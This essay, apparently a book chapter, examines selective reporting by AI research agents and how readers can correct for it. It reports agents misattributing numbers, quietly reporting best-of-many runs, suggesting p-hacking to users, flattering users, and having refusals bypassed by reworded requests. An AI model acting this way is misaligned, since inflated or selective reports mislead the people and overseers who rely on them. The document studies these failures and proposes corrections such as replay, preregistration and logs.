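In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often unsupported numbers in AI-written papers were misattributed rather than missing from the agent's files. They used a public benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote papers on fifteen open scientific problems. An AI judge had checked all 135 papers for integrity and passed 21. Two members of the research team then traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The rest had no source in the files. This does not prove that the agents invented them, because an agent may have calculated a number without saving it or taken it from the literature.

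The team also looked at which of the judge's criteria the papers failed. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it, and papers almost never failed the criteria for overt cheating, such as using test answers. The benchmark's creators describe the failures more harshly, attributing most of them to claims of work that the agent never did or to numbers that contradict its records. Both accounts can be right, because an agent can claim an experiment it never ran without reporting a number for it. According to Inc. Russia, the agents also narrowed the assigned task without saying so in 21 cases, which is closer to selective disclosure.

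The pass rate is uncertain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first had.

Misattribution may just be poor record-keeping. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in data analysis by language models, between lacking the skill to find the right answer and giving in to pressure for a different one. A misattributed number can still favour the claim of the paper it appears in, but the 256 labels do not show how often this happened.

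Tracing a reported number to its source does not show whether other results were left out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number when the text around it points to the right entry in the agent's files, and human readers agreed with 78 of its 85 certificates. The program could properly certify the 81% from the best of five runs, because that number does come from the run it describes, even though the other four runs went unreported.

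### Reporting the best of many runs

The clearest evidence of selection comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents had to discover a new technique for training AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the agents' results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that the agents' models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains.

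The agents' own reports were more favourable. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' account of the study, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Once Epoch removed the selection its rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

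An agent that reports its best score on each dataset, whichever run it came from, exaggerates more than one that reports all the scores from its best run. Suppose an agent makes ten runs and tests each on four datasets. The runs are equally good, and the noise in each score is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores on a dataset is on average 1.54 too high, as in the earlier example, so if the agent picks a winner for each dataset, its average over the four is inflated by the same amount. If it has to pick one run for all four, the noise partly cancels within each run, and the best run's average is only 0.77 too high. A reader who believes that the agent reported "its best run", when it in fact mixed results from several, would correct for only half of the exaggeration. She might also not realise that no single model achieved all the scores in the paper.

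*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how much of a selected gain remains on new data. Coding agents tried to improve a program's score on data from 2006, and the researchers then scored the same work on data from 2007.

| | 2006 data | 2007 data |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program, 446 runs that followed the rules | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Runs that did worse than the starting program | 0 | 33 |
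| Extra gain from taking the best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

Only about a quarter of the benefit from choosing the best of three attempts carried over to the later year. The agents' average gain also fell by two-thirds, and choosing among finished attempts cannot explain that drop. Part of it may come from selection during each run, since an agent that tunes a program to one year's data keeps whatever happens to work for that year.

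Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model or improve a chip design. When an agent concluded that an experiment had beaten its best result so far, it was right 16% of the time in the training task and 29% in the chip task. In the chip task, 20% of the experiments that agents judged not to be improvements actually were, so the agents' verdicts there were only slightly informative. Agents built on 91% of the supposed improvements in the training task and 52% in the chip task.

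If a research agent keeps only the results that looked like progress and drops the rest as dead ends, its report will consist largely of lucky results. This can happen even when the agent judges the report complete and fair and isn't trying to persuade anyone.

### Agents that reported weak results

The evidence from more open-ended research is different. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its language model, and further credit for experiments. Each paper's original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission. They scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and rejected both.

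Kirgis and colleagues analysed the logs and found five recurring failures:

- misjudging the standard for publishable research;
- responding unimaginatively to flaws in the research design;
- failing to back out of dead ends;
- misjudging the available time and money;
- drifting away from instructions.

The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets, found little, and presented these weak negative results as substantive findings rather than hiding them. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats. The papers would have misled readers about how much the experiments could show, but a persuader who wanted to claim a discovery is unlikely to have written them.

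The agents were less even-handed about their reviews. R&D World reports that they gave too much weight to the most lenient AI review tool and cited it in their final reports. The tool had in fact recommended accepting early drafts, but its verdict was the most favourable of several.

Two papers are too few to establish how often agents report selectively. The difference from InnovationEval may be due to the task. An agent trying to raise a score can gain by choosing among dozens of comparable runs, but an agent working on an open question has no interchangeable results to choose from. This is a conjecture, and the two studies also used different instructions and evaluators.

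Developers can also report selectively. Kirgis and colleagues note that a company can submit many AI-written papers for blind review, report the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits twenty such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Acceptance does depend partly on luck. When a leading machine-learning conference sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

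### When the request causes the selection

Meta uses an AI agent to help its staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe how the company guards against invented numbers in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*. The language model chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every figure it reports. Reports are not released if they have an empty section or a table that does not link to a calculation.

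These safeguards did not prevent selection. Experimenters want positive results, and in "a number of sessions" the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Daley and colleagues call this p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, but they do not give a rate for it. Some users asked for it more or less openly. One asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect.

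A four-week experiment contains 22 such periods. Analysts usually accept a 5% chance of a significant result when the product change does nothing. The four separate weeks alone give a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one looks significant, and the overlapping periods raise it further. Each figure would be a correct calculation from real data. Daley and colleagues add that the time an analyst needed for each comparison used to limit such searches, but an agent answers in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for these searches.

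Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, ran 640 sessions with two coding agents on four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for a significant result and called it misconduct. But their behaviour depended on how the request was worded, and Daley and colleagues note that a reworded request could get past the refusals.

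The wording of a request can also change what an agent reports without changing what it calculates. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study in which wording that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent did the same statistical analysis but changed which results it reported. Vaughan's account is brief and second-hand, so the size of the shift deserves some caution.

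Vaughan also gives figures from a related test, in which the agent Codex judged whether published findings could be reproduced. Compared with a neutral request, an invitation to confirm the findings raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible ones from 62.1% to 74.1%, but lowered its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. If every irreproducible finding it missed counts as a verdict of "reproducible", that verdict became more common but much less informative, as its likelihood ratio fell from 0.621/0.10, or 6.2, to 0.741/0.40, or 1.9. For a reader who began undecided, the verdict would raise the probability that a finding is reproducible to 0.65, compared with 0.86 under the neutral request.

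Users may cause selective reporting even when they aren't hoping for a particular answer. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant finding, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities a month. Its p-value was 0.019, meaning that a single comparison would show a relationship at least this strong 1.9% of the time if none existed. But ten variables, for example, would give 45 pairs. If the comparisons were independent and no variables were related, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be 1 − 0.981⁴⁵, or 58%.

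Kucharski asked the agent for interesting patterns, and reporting the strongest one was a natural way to answer. The agent also said that it had searched all the pairs. If he had passed on only the finding and the p-value, his readers could not have known that the finding came from a search.

### Advisers that please the user

A conversational assistant may select facts to suit the person who asks. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links sycophancy to less willingness to help others and more reliance on the AI. Bo and colleagues (2025) found that excessive sycophancy led to worse outcomes for novices working with language models, and that most users could not detect it.

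This research bears only indirectly on selective disclosure. Bo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for feedback on a design and hears that it is among the most intelligent the assistant has seen. That is flattery, a form of cheap talk. The assistant would be disclosing selectively if it told the user four real strengths of the design and left out a flaw it had also found.

An experiment could test for selective reporting by giving an assistant ten true points for a product and ten against, then changing only what the user says she hopes to hear. If the assistant mentions six drawbacks to a doubtful user and two to an enthusiastic one, it is choosing points to suit the user, even though every point is accurate. The experiment would also have to check which points the assistant considers important, since it could mention the same number of drawbacks to both users but leave out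 the serious ones for the enthusiastic user.

Advice that always follows the user's own opinion is worthless to her. Suppose she favours opening a café, and the assistant finds three true reasons to do it. If it would have found three equally good reasons against the café had she sounded reluctant, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her confidence, though she will probably become more confident anyway.

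Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them from deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. This goes further than American fraud law, which usually does not cover pure omissions. But both companies' rules concern deliberate conduct, so an agent that keeps its lucky results because it mistakes them for progress has arguably broken neither, even though readers of its report are just as badly informed.

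Assistants also receive selected evidence, and one that summarises a company's ten best test results without allowing for how the company chose them passes on that selection under its own name. Researchers could repeat Farina and colleagues' urn experiment with a model as the receiver to see whether it discounts a ball chosen from fifty more fully than people did. A model that has read about unraveling might do well in this game and still fail to discount a company's press release, so the test should also include ordinary documents.

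### Which premises of the theory hold

In the basic models, the sender has a fixed aim, but an agent's bias seems to change with the request, as the shift from 10% to 90% in supportive verdicts suggests. The person who wrote the request may be able to guess the bias, since it probably matches her own hopes, but someone who sees only the finished report cannot. Suppose such a reader thinks the request was equally likely to be neutral or to invite confirmation, and that on the same data a neutral request produces a supportive verdict 10% of the time and an inviting one 90% of the time. If the verdict is supportive, she should put the probability that the request invited confirmation at 0.9, and she has learned little about whether the hypothesis is true.

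A reader who doesn't know which way an agent leans can't correct for the lean by assuming the worst, just as the receiver couldn't when the appraiser might have worked for either side. An agent may understate its results, for example if it was prompted to be cautious. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dwelt on weak negative findings, so they would have misled a reader who expected every agent to promote its own discoveries.

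The size of the pool is also hard to guess. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, notes that asking an agent to repeat a paper's analysis under every reasonable choice of method has become trivial. Readers learn how much the result depends on those choices if the agent shows every version, but if it shows only one, they can't tell whether the pool held one analysis or thousands. As with the developer who tested in secret, readers should expect more tests when each takes less effort. Agents have reduced the effort of many analyses by an unknown amount, so readers should expect more hidden results but have little basis for saying how many more.

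The analyses an agent tried are often easier to count afterwards than a person's, because an agent usually leaves logs, while a scientist may not remember everything she tried. Epoch used transcripts to find the selective reporting in InnovationEval. Whoever ran the agent decides whether the reader can see those logs.

The theory's main safeguard is that senders expect skepticism and therefore disclose more. An AI agent may not respond this way. If its selection comes from habits learned in training, it will omit the same results whether its reader is trusting or skeptical, unless its instructions indicate which. A skeptical reader can still correct her own estimate, but her skepticism will not make the agent report the missing facts. The people who train the agent and write its instructions have to make it disclose more, and they will do so only if incomplete reports have bad consequences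 for them.

Readers can still discount selected results in the same way, because the calculation does not depend on the agent's motive. Three successes chosen from ten are equally weak evidence whether the agent wanted to persuade the reader, wanted to please its user or was answering a request for the best results. The reader needs to know how the agent chose the results, and she can study that without settling what, if anything, the agent was trying to do.

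## Correcting for selection in an AI agent's report

A reader who wants to correct one report needs to estimate how likely the agent was to write it if its claim were false. That depends on four things:

- which way the agent, or the person who instructed it, leans;
- how many results existed;
- who chose the ones in the report;
- what the same choices would have produced in a bad case.

The earlier write-up of three successful tests can serve as the example. A good method succeeds in 70% of tests and a bad one in 30%, and the reader starts undecided about which kind was tested.

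### Which way the agent leans

Suppose she knows that the agent ran ten tests and had room to report three. If it was promoting the method, the probability that the method is good is 0.62, as calculated earlier. If it was trying to discredit the method, it would have reported any failures, so all ten tests must have succeeded and the probability is 0.9998. If she thinks the two aims are equally likely, the probability is again 0.62, because an agent trying to discredit the method would rarely report three successes.

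The wording of the request does not always show which way an agent's report leans. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents political views and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration views found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views found a significant positive one. With two newer models, no agent found a significant effect that matched its assigned view.

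The newer agents still selected which results to report. When a request on behalf of a pro-immigration think tank asked for "the most compelling finding", OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and led with the one that had the clearest negative estimate. It leaned towards a strong result, even one that hurt the client's case. A reader should therefore consider what the requester would have counted as a success, which is often any significant result.

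### How many results existed, and who chose them

The table assumes that the agent was promoting the method.

| What the reader learns | Probability that the method is good |
|---|---|
| The agent ran three tests | 0.93 |
| It ran ten tests | 0.62 |
| It ran fifty tests | 0.50 |
| It ran ten tests, and the log shows three successes | 0.03 |
| It ran ten tests, and the log shows seven successes | 0.97 |
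| She drew three tests at random from the log, and all succeeded | 0.93 |

If she learns only the number of tests, she has to discount the three successes. If the log also gives the outcomes, she can ignore which results the agent chose to report and use the complete record, which may be much more or much less favorable than the report.

A reader without time to go through the log can draw three tests from it at random and read their results without correcting for selection, even if the agent ran fifty. She should draw only once and do it herself, since an agent asked for three random results may still choose them selectively.

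Often she has no log to show how many tests the agent ran. Suppose she thinks there is a one-half chance that it ran three, a quarter chance that it ran ten and a quarter chance that it ran fifty. She should use those weights to average the chances of getting a report of three successes, which gives 0.67 with a good method and 0.42 with a bad one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, and the probability that the method is good is 0.62. Averaging the probabilities for three, ten and fifty tests (0.93, 0.62 and 0.50) would give 0.74, which is too high because it ignores that an agent that ran many tests is more likely to have three successes to report.

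### Correcting a p-value for many analyses

Suppose there is no real effect, and an agent runs N independent analyses and reports the smallest p-value. By the same calculation as for Kucharski's pairs of variables, the chance that it is 0.01 or less is

1 − 0.99^N

This is 0.18 for 20 analyses and 0.63 for 100. The reader should use these figures in place of the reported 0.01.

An even simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of analyses. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.20 after 20 analyses and 1, the maximum, after 100. To meet the usual 5% standard after 20 analyses, the smallest p-value has to be 0.0025 or less.

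An agent's analyses are rarely independent, because they use the same data and often differ only in a detail. The correct figure would still be 0.01 if all 20 were the same analysis, and 0.04 if they fell into four independent groups of five identical ones. Bonferroni's 0.20 is an upper limit in every case, but it may be so far above the correct figure that it leads a reader to dismiss a real effect.

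A better figure has to account for the correlation between the analyses. If the reader has the data and code from a randomised experiment, she can shuffle the record of who received the treatment, which removes any effect, and run all 20 analyses on the shuffled data. After she repeats this many times, the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was 0.01 or less. This method accounts for the correlation without her having to measure it.

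All these methods need a list of analyses that someone fixed before seeing the data. An agent's list usually depends on what it finds. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study, which compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. One agent, GPT-6.1-Sol, counted 26 analyses and used a standard correction that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

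A correction based on the agent's own list can therefore be too weak, because it leaves out analyses that the agent would have run if the data had looked different. It can also be too strong, because it assumes the agent picked the smallest p-value from the list, when the agent may have chosen its analysis mostly for other reasons.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid the list altogether. They measure how much more often the agent chooses an analysis when that analysis gives a favourable result. This is possible because an agent, unlike a scientist, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. The method works as follows:

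1. The agent receives a request and the full data. It chooses an analysis, reports a p-value and leaves its code.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, for example a tenth of the participants each time, and runs the saved code on each.
3. She sorts the subsamples into two piles. In the favourable pile, the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported. In the other, it is higher.
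4. She gives subsamples from each pile to fresh copies of the agent, one each, with the original request. Each copy chooses its own analysis and then compares it with the original one.
5. She calculates the corrected p-value from the share of copies that chose the original analysis in each pile.

If p is the reported p-value, a is the share in the favourable pile and b is the share in the other, then

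corrected p-value = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

This formula is Bayes' rule. If there is no real effect, a fraction p of all datasets will give a p-value of p or less. The formula calculates how common such p-values are among only the datasets where the agent would have chosen this analysis. If a and b are equal, the agent's choice did not depend on the result, and the p-value does not change.

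| | Immigration and welfare | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | 0.0123 | 0.0252 |
| Copies that chose the same analysis, favourable pile | 79 of 500 | 143 of 1,135 |
| Copies that chose the same analysis, other pile | 32 of 500 | 133 of 1,850 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.0299 | 0.0433 |

Both corrected values are still below 0.05, but they are estimates from a limited number of copies. For the minimum wage, the upper 95% bound is 0.052, so that result no longer passes the paper's stricter test. For GPT-6.1-Sol's version of the minimum-wage analysis, replay gave 0.053, while the agent's own correction gave 0.70.

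The replays use parts of the original data because an agent may react to anything in its files. In early trials, agents noticed when the description of the data did not match the subsample and spent time trying to explain why.

### What replay assumes

The method requires several things to be true:

- Nobody changed the request after seeing results.
- The participants, or larger units such as countries, are independent of one another. This rules out time series.
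- The p-value would have been correct if someone had chosen the analysis in advance.
- The agent favours significant results about as strongly in a small sample as in the full one.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough to count.
- The agent describes its analysis accurately and can tell whether two analyses match.

The last assumption is uncomfortable in a method for checking agents. For the minimum-wage data, a stronger model reviewed the matches, which helps if the two models don't make the same mistakes. The requirement of frequent repetition also fails fairly often when the request is vague. In 19 of the 99 cases in a test with an open-ended request, no copy repeated the original analysis. The method gave no estimate in those cases and treated the results as not significant.

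Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on data they knew contained no effect. They simulated trials of an employment programme that did nothing, and asked GPT-6-Luna for one "compelling, defensible finding". It reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials. After correction, 5.1% were significant, close to the 5% that chance should produce. They also took data from three published studies and replaced the real treatments with meaningless ones. The agent reported significant results 97% of the time, and correction reduced this to 5.9%.

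The correction also loses some real findings. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the agent's corrected result was significant only 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

Agents behaved very differently across tasks, so a refusal to select results on one task is poor evidence that an agent will not select them on the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the smallest p-value in the minimum-wage data, although it had looked at about 30 results, and replay showed no sign of selection. But it reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials with no effect. GPT-6-Luna did so in every dataset based on one of the published studies, a trial of a workplace wellness programme.

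Replay is impractical for most readers. The minimum-wage analysis took 3,000 agent runs, and in some experiments choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running its code. The reader also needs the data, the exact request and access to the same model, so the person who commissioned the report is usually better able to replay the agent. Replay also can't correct for that person's own selection. If they ran the agent ten times and passed on the best report, replaying it would not reveal the other nine.

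### Registering a plan before the next model exists

Preregistration means publishing a plan before collecting the data. It prevents selection best when the data do not exist yet, because nobody can try different plans on them. But researchers who use a language model to label texts can try many prompts on a released model and then register the one that worked.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to using a model nobody has used yet. They develop the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The registered plan fixes the prompts, settings, dataset, statistical test and treatment of unusable answers. Over the period studied, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

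Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day was no lower in calories on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as a false finding if the share of wrong or biased labels was at least three percentage points above the true figure.

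| | False findings on one model | Number that disappeared on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 |
| Their own preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 |

The food-diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each run had at most 100 pairs of days, and a false finding required the model to pick the second day in 53% of them. If the models had chosen at random, about 31% of full runs would have reached that level by luck, and 69% of those would have fallen short on the next model, compared with the 73% observed. So the task shows that a new run filters out lucky results, but not that a prompt that really biases one model will fail on the next.

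The peer reviews are better evidence of that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of reviews as AI-written when it received ten at a time, and the next model to give usable answers labelled none.

A dishonest researcher can still limit the plan to one company's models, where Thomas and colleagues found that at least half of the false findings disappeared, though from small samples. He can also register many plans privately and publish only the one that works. If each plan has a 27% chance of carrying over and the outcomes are independent, ten plans give him a 96% chance of at least one false finding. A public registry that lists every plan would expose this.

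### Registering experiments on AI agents

Some research studies the agents themselves. For example, a researcher may test for anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls a model's estimates towards it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran this experiment in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could report only three models that agree and call the finding robust.

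Vaccaro proposes a template that fixes these choices in advance:

- the exact model versions, prompts and settings;
- the rules for retrying or excluding answers;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and how to interpret it.

Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. If they plan to check several versions, they must list them all and report every result. Vaccaro argues that sharing the final code is not enough, because it lets others repeat the chosen experiment without showing them the ones the researcher abandoned.

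The 2,430 versions show why such a template is needed, but Vaccaro did not test whether it reduces false findings. The template also relies on researchers to report their early trials honestly. Because the models already exist, a researcher can run the whole experiment in secret and register it afterwards. Running the registered experiment only on the next model released would prevent this, at least for experiments that don't need a particular model.

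### Logs, contrary evidence and independent copies

Most reports have no registered plan, so the reader has to ask for more information afterwards. She could ask for the strongest evidence against the conclusion, have independent copies of the agent repeat the work, or request a complete log, which is the only one of the three that shows how many facts the agent chose from.

The software that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent that summarises its own work can leave things out. The log should also cover every session on the project, or the user can share only the one that went well. Keeping the log takes little effort, but reading it can take longer than reading the report, and the owner may have to remove private data first. If the agent repeated one test many times, the reader needs only the number of tests and the number of successes. If it searched through different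 analyses, the log shows what it tried, but not what it would have tried on other data.

Asking for contrary evidence takes only one more question, but she may learn very little from the answer. Suppose the agent ran ten tests, reported three successes and, when asked for a failure, truthfully produces one. The probability that the method is good falls only from 0.62 to 0.61, because nearly every good method also fails at least once in ten tests. If she asks for three failures and gets them, the probability falls to 0.50. If the agent has only two failures to report, the other eight tests succeeded and the probability rises to 0.99.

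Someone reading an AI agent's report would do better to ask how many tests failed than to ask for any contrary evidence, provided the agent counts correctly. The open request is more useful when the problem is one she has never thought of, because a count of failed tests would not reveal it.

Running independent copies of an agent shows how much a conclusion depends on one agent's choices, but copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the immigration request 20 times on the full data, 13 of the agents led with the same analysis. Replay showed that the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when its result was at least as favourable as the one reported, so the agreement could have falsely reassured a reader. Copies that work on the same data also see the same chance patterns.

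The copies are more useful if they collect new evidence. The reader can tell one copy to run three new tests and report all three results. Three successes would then have their full likelihood ratio of 12.7, and she would not need to know how many tests the first agent ran. This requires three more tests, which may be trivial for a small program but impractical for a large training run. She also has to set the number of copies beforehand and count every result, because choosing the best result from several copies would create a new pool to select from.
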